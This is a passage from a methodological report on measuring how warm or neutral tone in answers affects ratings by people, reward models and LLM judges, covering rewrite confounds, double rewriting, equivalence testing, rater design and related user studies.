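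To find out whether the judge's verdicts resembled people's, the researchers recruited 138 people and kept the answers of 129. Each person compared 20 pairs from a set of 240, without knowing which text was the original. Participants agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's correlation with the group's average view was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical participant. The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for one person, but the percentages in the table are still a model's verdicts on a question that people find hard.

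Some of those verdicts are probably false alarms. In a preliminary trial, a similar judge compared 100 pairs that were supposed to be equally certain and reported a change in 13 of them, nine towards greater certainty. False alarms at that rate would explain only part of the figures for science, but a larger part of those for radiology. The prompt for scientific findings also included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the original. A rewrite meant to change only the tone should alter fewer words, and so perhaps fewer hedges.

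Asking models to preserve certainty helped only partly. Adding instructions to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text" lowered the average rate of certainty changes in scientific paraphrases from 50.6 to 40.1 percent. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, which should reduce the error in a tone test's average more than the error in any single pair. Removing the randomness from the models' word choices made the problem worse, and larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27.4 percent of radiology paraphrases, only slightly less than the much smaller Haiku.

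A rewrite for warmth could therefore change confidence too. The "model rewrite" in the first table omits the word "about". If raters reward confidence, they may score it higher for that reason, and the experimenter would attribute the gain to warmth. A warmer rewrite might also sound less confident, for instance if the model softens a correction with "I think". Belem and colleagues did not test rewrites for warmth, so the size and direction of this effect are unknown.

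### Checking the pairs

In a manipulation check for warmth, people rate how warm each version sounds. Different people should score accuracy, since a question about warmth draws attention to it. Asking the warmth raters about confidence is also useful, because if the warm versions also sound more confident, the pairs can't show which of the two affected the accuracy scores.

Shi and colleagues ran a check of this kind for empathy, one part of warmth. People rated the empathy of single responses from 1 to 5, and no one saw two versions of the same response. Each response got three to five ratings, and the researchers compared the median ratings to decide which version of a pair was more empathetic.

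They then compared these human orderings with several automatic measures, including the SocioT Warmth score, which is based on the probabilities that the small language model GPT-2 assigns to a text. The score matched people's orderings in only 31 percent of comparisons, when chance would give 50 percent. This figure combines 50.7 percent agreement on pairs of similar length, which is no better than chance, with 11.7 percent agreement on pairs of an empathetic response and a short neutral one.

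The likely cause is length. The reply "OK." scored 0.153 for warmth, while two sympathetic sentences offering to listen scored 0.091. Warm rewrites often add words, so anyone relying on this score could throw out the pairs where the change of tone worked best.

The other measures did little better on the pairs of similar length. The best agreed with people 60.7 percent of the time, and GPT-4o did so 57.2 percent of the time. The researchers had balanced the lengths in these pairs and toned down stock apologies and reassurances, which may have left little difference in empathy to detect. Any careful matching carries this risk. If raters give both versions the same score, they may be ignoring tone, or they may not have noticed any difference.

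To check the content, a checker lists the claims in each version, pairs them up, and marks each one as kept, added, dropped or altered, noting how certain it sounds. In the first table, the new answer fails because of the pasta, and the model rewrite fails because "about 93 °C" has become "93 °C". Belem and colleagues had a model do something similar for whole scientific abstracts, matching each claim to its counterpart before comparing certainty. In a large test, a model can do most of the checking, but people should check a sample.

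An overall similarity score is not enough to check that the content has stayed the same, because it would not catch a missing hedge. Programs compute the score by turning two texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measuring how close the lists are. When Belem and colleagues did this for the findings they had deliberately made more or less certain, the typical similarity was close to 1, the maximum.

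It is hard to match the length of warm and cold responses without changing their content, because the cold response needs something else in place of the warm words. In one example pair from Shi and colleagues, the user has planted 90 geraniums and 40 fewer petunias, and wants to know the total. Both responses correctly answer 140 and are similar in length, but the warm one adds praise and good wishes, while the cold one shows the subtraction, 90 − 40 = 50, and gives the total twice. A rater who prefers the cold response may like it for the working rather than the tone.

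To control for length, the experimenter could add a third version of each answer, made of the neutral version plus a neutral sentence about as long as the warm phrases. If raters score the warm version above this one, length is not the reason. However, they might mark the padded version down for saying something pointless, which would exaggerate the effect of warmth.

### Rewriting twice

Checks of this kind find only the faults that somebody thought to look for. Double rewriting is meant to cancel the others as well. Reber and colleagues' version, RATE ("Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators"), compares two rewrites with each other instead of comparing an original with its rewrite.

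For warmth, it works as follows:

1. Collect responses and label each one warm ($w = 1$) or neutral ($w = 0$).
2. Have a language model rewrite each response in the opposite tone.
3. Have the model rewrite the result back into the original tone.
4. Score both rewrites and subtract the neutral one's score from the warm one's.
5. Average the differences over all the responses.

Let $R(x, y)$ be the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. $\mathrm{Re}(y, 1)$ is a warm rewrite of $y$, and $\mathrm{Re}(y, 0)$ is a neutral one. The ordinary single-rewrite method estimates the effect from one response as

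$$\tilde{\delta} = \begin{cases} R(x, y) - R(x, \mathrm{Re}(y, 0)) & \text{if } w = 1 \\ R(x, \mathrm{Re}(y, 1)) - R(x, y) & \text{if } w = 0 \end{cases}$$

Double rewriting uses

$$\delta = \begin{cases} R(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y, 0), 1)) - R(x, \mathrm{Re}(y, 0)) & \text{if } w = 1 \\ R(x, \mathrm{Re}(y, 1)) - R(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y, 1), 0)) & \text{if } w = 0 \end{cases}$$

The original response $y$ appears in the second formula only as material for rewriting, and nobody scores it.

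Reber and colleagues demonstrate the difference by testing whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. They added typos to the reviews that started with one. One began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", and a reward model gave it −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great", correcting the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. The second rewrite began "It was great" and also scored −5.6.

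The original starts with a vowel, so $w = 1$. The single-rewrite method gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if starting with a vowel lowered the reward model's score. Double rewriting gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, because neither text it compares has typos.

Researchers who train a model to be warm can also mistake the effects of the training material for effects of warmth. Shi and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model on conversations rewritten in a warm tone, and its accuracy on school maths problems fell from 82 to 59 percent. A copy trained on the same conversations in their original wording fell to 55 percent. Most of the loss apparently came from the training material, which the researchers could see only by comparing the two trained copies.

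### When do the errors cancel?

Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. One is that the off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The model must be as likely to correct typos when it makes a text warm as when it makes it neutral. The other is that these changes add to the score separately from the tone:

$$R = R_{\text{tone and fixed content}} + R_{\text{off-target changes}}$$

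The second term then has the same average in both rewrites, and subtraction removes it.

The additive assumption fails if an off-target change affects the score differently in the two tones. For example, a rater might like polished grammar in a neutral answer but find it insincere in a warm one. A rating scale with a maximum is also a problem, because correcting the typos may bring the score so close to the maximum that warmth can't raise it further. The two assumptions are sufficient for the proof, but the method may also work in some cases that don't meet them exactly.

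The researchers tested the method on real texts in which they had planted a misleading pattern. In the vowel test, they put typos in a growing share of the words. The single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. They then tested whether length affected a program that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, while making the positive reviews in the sample increasingly long. Both estimates were near zero, but only the double-rewrite estimate held steady. In a third test, on how helpfulness affects a reward model's scores, both estimates stayed roughly constant, and the double-rewrite estimate was again steadier.

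These tests support the method for faults such as typos, which a model corrects whichever way it is rewriting, but none of them involved warmth. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to make pairs for sycophancy, length, jargon and other features. Their sample pair for sycophancy shows that making a response friendlier can also strengthen its claim. The plain response says that exercise "provides multiple health benefits", while the flattering one refers to "how perfectly exercise aligns with optimal health outcomes". The researchers caution that such artificial changes may not cover the ways people and models naturally phrase things.

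The assumption about direction may well fail for warmth, because adding warmth tends to lengthen a text and removing it tends to shorten it. The warm boiling-point answer from the start of this report, with its "What a lovely thing to wonder about!" and "Take care up there!", is 11 words longer than the neutral one. Suppose a rater doesn't care about warmth but gives 0.01 points for every extra word. If a model adds those 11 words when making the answer warm and removes them when making it neutral, the warm rewrite will always score 0.11 points more. Under double rewriting, this difference will be mistaken for an effect of warmth, whichever version came first.

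The planted-pattern tests might not reveal this error, because they check whether an estimate changes with the mix of original responses, and here the estimate would stay at 0.11.

Double rewriting can also fail to remove changes of meaning. The false statement about what a criminal justice degree is "unable" to do scored 0.039, compared with 0.107 for the original. The second rewrite made the statement true again and scored 0.109. The difference between the two rewrites puts the effect of positive sentiment at 0.070, but much of it may come from the reward model scoring a statement higher for being true.

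The "task rabbit" response shows a different problem. Its second rewrite was supposed to restore the negative tone, but it kept the explanation, still began "Certainly!" and didn't bring back the apology. The manipulation and content checks therefore need to compare the two rewrites with each other, because comparing each with the original could miss this fault.

Rewriting poses a further difficulty if each round makes the text more certain. When Belem and colleagues had models repeatedly paraphrase their own output, most of the change in the scientific findings came in the first round. That pattern suits double rewriting, because both of the texts it compares have been rewritten at least once. In the radiology sentences, though, certainty kept rising. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 percent of them more certain after one round and 40 percent after five.

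Suppose each rewrite adds $d$ points to the score by making the text sound more certain. If the original is neutral, the warm version has been rewritten once and the neutral version twice, so the estimated effect of warmth is too low by $d$. If the original is warm, the estimate is too high by $d$. With equal numbers of warm and neutral originals, these errors cancel in the average. A test that starts only from neutral answers underestimates the effect of warmth by $d$.

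Balancing the set of originals doesn't remove the difference in length, because the warm version is longer whichever version is the original. Whether that counts as an error depends on the purpose of the test. An experimenter who wants to know whether raters favour warm responses as models actually write them might reasonably include the extra words in the effect. One who wants to know whether raters respond to warmth itself has to separate it from length, either by matching the lengths of the two versions or by adding the padded neutral version.

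## How is the effect of tone measured, and what can distort the measurement?

Raters either score each version in a matched pair or choose between the two. The experimenter then estimates the effect of tone from those ratings and checks whether chance or a flaw in the design could have produced it.

### Scores and choices

For scores, the tone effect is the average paired difference, where $n$ is the number of pairs:

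$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s_i^{\text{warm}} - s_i^{\text{neutral}}\right)$$

A positive result means warmth raised scores on average, and zero means it had no average effect. If the differences have a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error of their average is $s/\sqrt{n}$.

Comparing warm and neutral versions of the same answer makes the result more precise, because a difficult question tends to lower both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared effect. Suppose the scores in each tone have a standard deviation of 1.0, and the scores within a pair have a correlation of 0.8. With 100 pairs, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.06. It would be about 0.14 if the 100 warm answers and the 100 neutral ones came from unrelated questions.

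The direction of the difference matters as well as its size. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) points out that a measure of distance from zero is positive even when nothing has changed. With 100 pairs and a standard deviation of 1.0, a tone with no effect would still typically give an average about 0.08 points above or below zero. The flip rate, the share of verdicts that change when the tone does, has the same weakness because a rater who wavers at random also changes some verdicts.

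Reward models have no common scale, so a one-point difference may be large for one model and trivial for another. To compare models, Reber and colleagues convert the average difference into standard deviations.

When raters choose between a warm and a neutral version, the usual measure is the win rate, the share of pairs in which they choose the warm one, with a tie counting as half a win. A win rate of 50 percent means no effect on average. If raters choose the warm version in 46 of 100 pairs, the neutral one in 34, and call the other 20 a tie, the win rate is 56 percent. The standard error is about 4 points, so the 6-point difference from 50 percent could easily be chance.

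A win rate measures how often raters choose the warm version, but not how strongly they prefer it. A reward model that added 0.001 points to every warm response would have a win rate of 100 percent on perfectly matched pairs, although that bonus would rarely outweigh a difference in content. Both measures can also hide disagreement among raters. If half the raters always choose the warm version and the other half never do, the win rate is 50 percent, and only the individual raters' results show that tone decided every choice.

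### Why test wrong answers as well as right ones?

In a crossed design, each question has a correct answer and a wrong one, and the experimenter writes each answer in both tones. The table gives invented average accuracy ratings on a five-point scale.

| | Neutral | Warm | Effect of warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 4.2 | 4.4 | +0.2 |
| Wrong answers | 2.6 | 3.2 | +0.6 |
| Gap between them | 1.6 | 1.2 | −0.4 |

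Warmth adds 0.4 points on average, but it adds more to wrong answers than to correct ones. This difference in effect is called an interaction, and it reduces the gap between correct and wrong answers from 1.6 points to 1.2. (That the interaction and the average effect are both 0.4 is a coincidence.)

The interaction matters more than the average effect because accuracy ratings are supposed to separate right answers from wrong ones. If warmth added 0.4 points to every answer, the gap between correct and wrong warm answers would still be 1.6, and a system choosing the best of several warm answers would make the same choice as it would without the added points. With the interaction, raters are worse at separating right answers from wrong ones when the answers are warm. If these points worked like Bradley-Terry scores, a correct answer would beat a wrong one 83 percent of the time when both were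 neutral, but 77 percent when both were warm.

A uniform bonus does distort comparisons between answers that differ in tone. A bonus of 0.4 would cut a neutral correct answer's lead over a warm wrong one from 1.6 points to 1.2. In the table, the lead is only 1.0, which would mean the correct answer wins 73 percent of the time.

An experimenter who tested only correct answers would find an effect of 0.2 and might conclude that warmth hardly matters. Some of the difference between 0.2 and 0.6 could come from the scale's upper limit. One remedy is to ask for stricter scoring. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, told LLM judges that only exceptional answers deserved 7 or more out of 10. The average score for unaltered answers fell from about 8.5 to about 5.5, which left more room for scores to rise.

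Research on misinformation has a similar problem. A warning that made people doubt everything they read would reduce belief in false headlines, so it would look like a success in a study that tested only false headlines. *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) recommends measuring how well people tell true content from false.

However, an interaction takes more data to measure than an average effect. If half the pairs are correct and half are wrong, and the differences vary equally in both halves, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the average effect would therefore take four times as many pairs.

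Some experiments include only part of the crossed design. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had LLM judges compare responses that followed three formatting instructions with responses that broke one, two or all three. They then made only the faulty responses more assertive. This can show whether an assertive tone makes up for a fault, but not whether judges would still spot the fault if both responses were assertive, as might happen if both came from the same confident-sounding model.

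### When can an experimenter conclude that tone has no effect?

Suppose 25 pairs give an average difference of 0.3 points, with a standard deviation of 1.0. This difference is not statistically significant, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.1 to 0.7. The raters may be ignoring warmth or adding more than half a point for it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that "with a small enough evaluation, nothing is detectable", although it discusses a different kind of comparison.

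Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) cites a survey of one psychology journal in which about 38 percent of the articles with non-significant results did this.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before collecting any ratings, the experimenter fixes a margin $m$, the smallest tone effect that would matter. The starting assumption is that the true effect is at least that large in one direction or the other, and the data have to rule this out. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests:

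$$t_L = \frac{\bar{d} + m}{s/\sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad t_U = \frac{\bar{d} - m}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

A sufficiently high $t_L$ rules out effects of $-m$ or lower, and a sufficiently low $t_U$ rules out effects of $m$ or higher. Both tests succeed at the 5 percent level when the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between $-m$ and $m$, and the experimenter can then conclude that the effect is smaller than the margin in either direction.

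An ordinary significance test and an equivalence test together have four possible outcomes. The table shows each one with invented results, using a standard deviation of 1.0 and a margin of 0.1.

| Pairs | Average difference | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.30 | −0.04 to 0.64 | Undecided |
| 900 | 0.03 | −0.02 to 0.08 | No detectable effect, and any effect is below the margin |
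| 900 | 0.30 | 0.25 to 0.35 | A real effect, above the margin |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.05 to 0.09 | A real effect, but below the margin |

The number of pairs depends mainly on the margin. For an error rate of 5 percent, power of 80 percent (an 80 percent chance that the test succeeds) and a true effect of zero, it is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2\, s^2}{m^2}$$

The 1.645 comes from the error rate, and the 1.282 comes from allowing a 10 percent risk of failure on each side. With a standard deviation of 1.0, a margin of 0.1 needs about 857 independent pairs, while a margin of 0.3 needs about 96. These figures assume the best case, in which the true effect is zero. If it were 0.05, a margin of 0.1 would need nearly 2,500 pairs.

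A wider margin makes equivalence easier to claim, but a margin of 0.3 points allows a bias half as large as the 0.6 points that wrong answers gained in the crossed table. The margin should depend on how people will use the scores. If two leading models usually differ by 0.2 points, a tone effect of 0.3 could reverse their order. When researchers have no such basis, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect their sample could reliably detect. This is practical, but it lets a smaller study claim equivalence with a wider margin.

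Choosing the margin after seeing the results is worse, because any set of results will pass if the margin is wide enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the narrowest margin that each of its results would pass, but treats these figures only as limits on how large an effect could be. One of these margins was 0.427 standard deviations, and the paper says a result like that should count as inconclusive.

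Xu and colleagues checked whether their rewrites had changed the quality of the answers. People compared 250 answers with versions of a different length, and another 250 with versions in a different emotional tone. On the five-point scale, 3 meant equal quality. The lowest average was 2.94, which was not significantly different from 3. Because this did not establish equality, they also tested for equivalence with a margin of 0.3, and all the results passed. That margin was generous for a five-point scale, but even the lowest average would have passed with a margin of 0.12.

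An experimenter can also plant an effect of known size in the data to see how often a test would miss it. Kumar did this in an audit of how strongly language models prefer stereotyped sentences, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. With about 360 items, the analysis detected a planted shift of 0.06 in 94 percent of runs, but a shift of 0.02 in only 19 percent. Detecting the smaller shift reliably would have taken about 850 items. When a test usually misses effects of a certain size, it also tends to overestimate the ones it detects, because only overestimates reach significance.

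### What each rater sees

Raters who see both versions of an answer may guess what the experiment is testing. A rater who reads "At 2,000 metres, water boils at about 93 °C" and then sees the same sentence after "What a lovely thing to wonder about!" knows that only the opening differs. They may give both versions the same score to be fair, or favour the warm one because they think the experimenter expects it. Showing each rater only one version of any answer, chosen at random, and comparing the average scores is safer. It is also somewhat less precise, because different people score the two versions.

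An LLM judge can score the two versions in separate conversations, so it doesn't remember the first when it scores the second. Comparing them side by side can change the result. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that direct comparison strengthened LLM judges' preference for features such as an authoritative tone. Tripathi and colleagues gave judges responses of equal quality that differed in manner. Judges that scored them separately gave identical scores in 85 to 93 percent of cases, but judges called a tie in only 2 to 7 percent of direct comparisons. Adding an appealing manner to the response that a judge had liked less reversed its preference in about 35 percent of direct comparisons and 9 percent of separate scorings.

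A judge comparing two responses with the same content has little except tone to go on. Separate scores can understate the effect of tone, since a seven-point scale is too coarse to register a slight preference. The test should use whichever method the raters will use in practice, because results from separate scoring are weak evidence about a leaderboard based on comparisons.

The order of the versions can also distort the measurement. Suppose a rater doesn't care about tone but picks the first response 60 percent of the time. If the warm version always comes first, its win rate will be 60 percent. Putting each version first in half the comparisons brings the win rate back to 50 percent.

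Running each comparison in both orders doesn't fix a test in which the order has a very strong effect. A judge that always picks the first response will produce a win rate of exactly 50 percent, even if it would otherwise favor one tone. Tripathi and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and combined the results, but left out OpenAI's models, partly because they so strongly favored one position. When people score many answers in a row, a neutral answer may also seem cold after a very warm one, so each person should see the answers in a different random order.

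### Which answers the raters see

Suppose 2,000 people each rate one version of the boiling-point answer. The result will be very precise, but it will only apply to that answer. Perhaps "What a lovely thing to wonder about!" sounds patronising, or perhaps warmth has more influence on questions about health than on questions about physics. The experimenter needs many questions to draw conclusions about warm answers in general.

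An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose the true effect of warmth varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.5, and individual paired differences vary around each question's effect with a standard deviation of 1.0. If an experimenter collects 2,000 paired differences spread over five questions, the standard error is 0.22, almost all of it due to the choice of questions. If the same number are spread over 100 questions, it is 0.05. An analysis that ignored the variation between questions would give 0.02 in both cases.

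*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* describes this mistake in brain-imaging research. The remedy in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* is to treat both the participants and the material as samples from larger populations. For a tone test, the model could be

$$s_{ij} = \alpha_i + \gamma_j + (\mu + a_i + b_j)\,w_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s score for answer $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is 1 if the rater saw the warm version and 0 otherwise. $\alpha_i$ is the general level of scores for the answer, and $\gamma_j$ is the general level of scores from the rater. $\mu$ is the average effect of warmth, $a_i$ and $b_j$ adjust that effect for the particular answer and rater, and $e_{ij}$ is the remaining variation. The standard error of $\mu$ reflects how much the estimate could vary with different answers and different raters.

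Psychologists testing reaction times face the same choice between more people and more material. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition, such as 40 people responding to 40 words each. That figure is for reaction times and may not suit ratings of tone, but balancing people and items is sensible for both.

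Adding more LLM judges doesn't make up for a shortage of questions either. Kumar's ten models all read the same translated sentences, so a bad translation could affect all ten scores. Kumar therefore averaged the ten models' results for each item before testing whether the change was larger than chance would explain.

Testing only one strength of tone can also mislead. Raters might like "Good question" but find "What a truly wonderful question, my dear friend!" insincere. Researchers who tested only the second phrase could wrongly conclude that raters dislike all warmth. Testing three or four levels, from slight to effusive, would show whether the effect grows, levels off or reverses.

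### Dropped responses and combined scores

Random assignment makes the warm and neutral groups comparable, but removing responses or raters afterwards can make them less comparable if tone affected which ones the experimenter removed. Hosking and colleagues took this risk when they excluded refusals from their main analysis, because the instruction to be cautious had caused many of the refusals.

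Coppock (2019) discusses a close parallel. Researchers emailed election officials under different names, and 70.5 percent replied to non-Latino white names but 64.8 percent to Latino names. The researchers then compared how friendly the replies were. Some officials may have replied only to the non-Latino names. If those officials tend to be curt, they lower the average friendliness only of replies to non-Latino names. The comparison could then make officials seem friendlier to Latino correspondents than they are.

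Dropping raters who fail a manipulation check is also a mistake. The experiment is meant to explain the ratings of people who don't notice that an answer is warm as well as those who do, and removing the first kind only from the warm group makes the groups no longer comparable. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2019), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, found errors of this general kind in 46.7 percent of the experimental articles that three political science journals published from 2012 to 2014. The resulting bias can go in either direction and be of any size.

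A safer approach is to keep the refusals and give them a score fixed in advance. If a rewrite has changed the facts, the experimenter can remove both versions of that answer before anyone rates them. The result will then apply only to answers that a model can rewrite without changing the facts, but the two groups will still be comparable.

Selecting results by their outcome is a related error. Xu and colleagues added seven kinds of favourable cue to answers, such as a note that an expert had refined the text, but summarised the effect by averaging only the five kinds that raised scores. They disclose this, but for the model Llama 3.1 8B, their separate results give an average rise of 0.23 points for those five kinds and only 0.07 for all seven.

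Combining different qualities in one overall score can also hide the effect of tone on any one of them. Suppose an overall score averages five criteria, and warmth adds half a point to accuracy but nothing to the other four. The overall score rises by only 0.1, which a small test would miss. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), on LLM judges of scientific ideas, uses the term "aggregation dilution" for what can happen when scores are combined. A rise of 0.1 in the overall score could also reflect raters' legitimate taste for friendliness.

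Written comments can help tell these cases apart. *Style over Substance?* (2026) found that more confident wording in scientific papers changed LLM reviewers' scores, which aspects they raised, and how favourably they discussed them. If a reviewer praises the evidence in the confident version but not in the other, tone has probably affected more than the reviewer's opinion of the writing.

### How spelling and punctuation can alter a measured bias

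Even changes unrelated to tone can alter a judge's verdict. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* with 42 questions that invite a stereotype. In one, two employees work a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is "Who lacked the stamina?" The researchers filled in 91 pairs of names for each question, making 3,822 items, and had a language model write a response to each.

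Four LLM judges then classified each response as supporting the first person, the second person or neither. Ryu and colleagues counted "neither" as neutral and any other answer as biased. They gave the judges the same responses again with typing errors, informal spelling, missing punctuation, informal spelling with words from regional varieties of English, or a mixture of the first three. They added each kind of noise at five strengths, from 10 to 100 percent, and regarded 30 percent as closest to what people really write.

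At that strength, typing errors changed 1.2 to 10.7 percent of verdicts, depending on the judge. The table shows how many changed from neutral to biased and from biased to neutral.

| Judge | Neutral to biased | Biased to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

The Llama model would therefore overestimate the amount of stereotyping in carelessly typed text, at least relative to its own judgments of clean text.

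Ryu and colleagues compared these counts with an even split, but random switching would produce more changes from neutral to biased than the reverse. A neutral verdict can change only to a biased one, while a biased verdict can change to neutral or to favouring the other person. Llama also began with more neutral verdicts than biased ones, about 2,100 against 1,700. If typing errors only made it switch at random, changes from neutral to biased would be about two and a half times as common as the reverse. Its actual ratio of 120 is far above that, and Qwen's 5.6 is clearly above it too. Gemma's 3.4 could be due to random switching, and GPT-5.4 shows no sign that typing errors make its verdicts more biased.

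The 3,822 items come from only 42 questions, so a few odd questions could have produced the result. Ryu and colleagues checked for this using the mixture of noise. For Llama, changes towards bias outnumbered changes away from it on 41 of the 42 questions and equalled them on the other.

The experiment also shows why testing one strength of noise isn't enough. When every eligible word had a typing error, Llama's changes rose to 403 towards bias and 8 away from it. False alarms increased, but the ratio of changes towards bias to changes away from it fell from 120 to 50. An experimenter who tested only the strongest noise would therefore have underestimated how one-sided the milder errors were.

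No one checked that the altered responses kept their meaning, and some typing errors garbled the names, as when "Debra Reeves" became "Derba Reevea". A judge that couldn't match a name might have guessed. Missing punctuation and capital letters still altered 0.7 to 4.3 percent of verdicts, and they are a better test of harmless changes because they leave the names readable.

These verdicts were about stereotypes, so they can't show how much spelling would distort a test of warmth. But warm rewrites often use exclamation marks and informal wording, and an LLM judge may react to those features rather than to warmth.

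### Adding a control rewrite

The remedy is a control rewrite, which changes the wording of the neutral answer but keeps its tone. For example, "At 2,000 metres, water boils at about 93 °C" could become "Water boils at about 93 °C at 2,000 metres." Raters also score this version, and the experimenter checks whether the warm rewrite changes scores more than the control does.

A control rewrite that keeps the original tone is particularly useful for interpreting flip rates. Suppose a warm rewrite changes a judge's verdict in 12 percent of cases and a control rewrite changes it in 9 percent. Without the control, all 12 percent would look like an effect of warmth, when tone may account for only 3 percentage points. The 35 percent that Tripathi and colleagues found may also include flips that tone didn't cause, because a rewrite in the same tone might have reversed a judge's first preference if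 it was a close call.

Kumar used reworded English sentences as controls to test whether models really stereotype less in other languages than in English. Three sets came from translating the original sentences into German, Finnish or Japanese and back, and a fourth came from a language model rewording them. Rewording typically changed a model's average score by 0.008. Translation into Spanish lowered the score by 0.007, which rewording alone could explain, while translation into Hindi lowered it by 0.030.

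For individual sentences, rewording English changed the scores almost as much as translation did, with standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.21. Unlike the changes from translation, those from rewording mostly cancelled out in the average. A tone test should therefore compare warm and control rewrites by both the average change in score and how much individual scores change.

A control has to change the text about as much as the warm rewrite does. Translating Kumar's sentences into German and back often returned the original wording, which made the scores look more stable than they were. The control also needs its own manipulation check, because a model asked only to rephrase an answer may make it sound more certain.

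The tone effect on average scores is the warm version's average score minus the control's. As in double rewriting, subtracting cancels out changes that both rewrites make, but not changes that only the warm rewrite makes, such as added exclamation marks.

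## Do human raters reward warmth and apology?

Warm responses win more votes than neutral ones on a public leaderboard, but it is much less clear that warmth is the reason. Few experiments have tested this by rewording an answer more warmly and asking people to judge it. The two that come closest measured whether people went along with a chatbot, not how accurate they thought it was, and their results conflict. Most of the other evidence comes from comparisons in which the content changed along with the tone.

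People notice warmth. *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), a survey of Australians, found that people thought one of two health summaries was much more empathetic than the other, and attributed the difference mainly to tone and word choice, not clinical content. Shi and colleagues also had people rate the empathy of answers with similar content. But a rating of empathy ought to depend on tone, so these results can't show a warmth bias.

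### Warm rewrites of the same answers

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used a nearly crossed design. They gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. About half the participants saw only neutral answers, and the rest saw only warm rewrites of them. The warm answers opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could search the web or ask another chatbot before choosing.

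The researchers recorded whether people chose the same answer as the chatbot. The table converts their estimates into odds.

| Chatbot's answer | Odds of agreeing with the warm chatbot, relative to the neutral one | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.9 | 0.97 to 3.8 |
| Wrong | 2.1 | 1.1 to 3.9 |
| All answers | 1.6 | 0.94 to 2.7 |

If someone would agree with the neutral chatbot half the time, odds of 2.1 mean they would agree with the warm one about two thirds of the time.

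The paper concludes that warmth increases agreement with wrong answers, because only that result is statistically significant. But the estimate for correct answers is almost the same and only just misses significance, and chance could easily produce a larger difference between the two. If the effect is real, warmth seems more likely to increase agreement with the chatbot about equally whether it is right or wrong than to make people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

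Warmth had no detectable effect on how many questions people got right, even when the chatbot was wrong. This may be partly because a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick one of two other wrong answers.

The estimates themselves may also be unreliable. The analysis adjusted for people's trust in chatbots and for how difficult they thought each question was for the chatbot, but the researchers measured both after people had seen the answers. If warmth changed either, the adjustment could bias the result, a mistake that Montgomery and colleagues often found in political science. The analysis also allowed for some questions being harder than others, but not for warmth mattering more on some questions. With only six questions, the intervals are probably too narrow.

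The same team got a different result when they measured persuasion. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the United Kingdom about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Participants read an expert assessment that recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. The assistant used the same arguments in every condition, but its tone was either warm or neutral, and it either did or didn't explain the arguments in terms of the participant's work or hobbies. Participants rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

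Warmth made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive than the neutral version when it made no personal references, and about 4 points more persuasive when it did. These effects average to a loss of about 1.5 points, which is close to zero. Warmth had no detectable effect on trust in the assistant or on whether people changed their minds about approving the money.

The researchers suggest that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent on a formal subject, and that praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade. They didn't test either explanation. Warmth had made the answers easier to read, and once the analysis adjusted for length and readability, the 7-point loss was no longer significant. Because changing the tone had changed length and readability too, the adjustment can't separate the effect of tone from that of readability.

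Both experiments tested a rather effusive kind of warmth, with greetings, praise and emojis. People already found the neutral versions of the chatbot fairly warm, rating them above the middle of the warmth scale, at 4.78 in the quiz (against 5.66 for the warm version) and 4.49 in the flood experiment. A comparison with a colder chatbot might have produced a larger effect.

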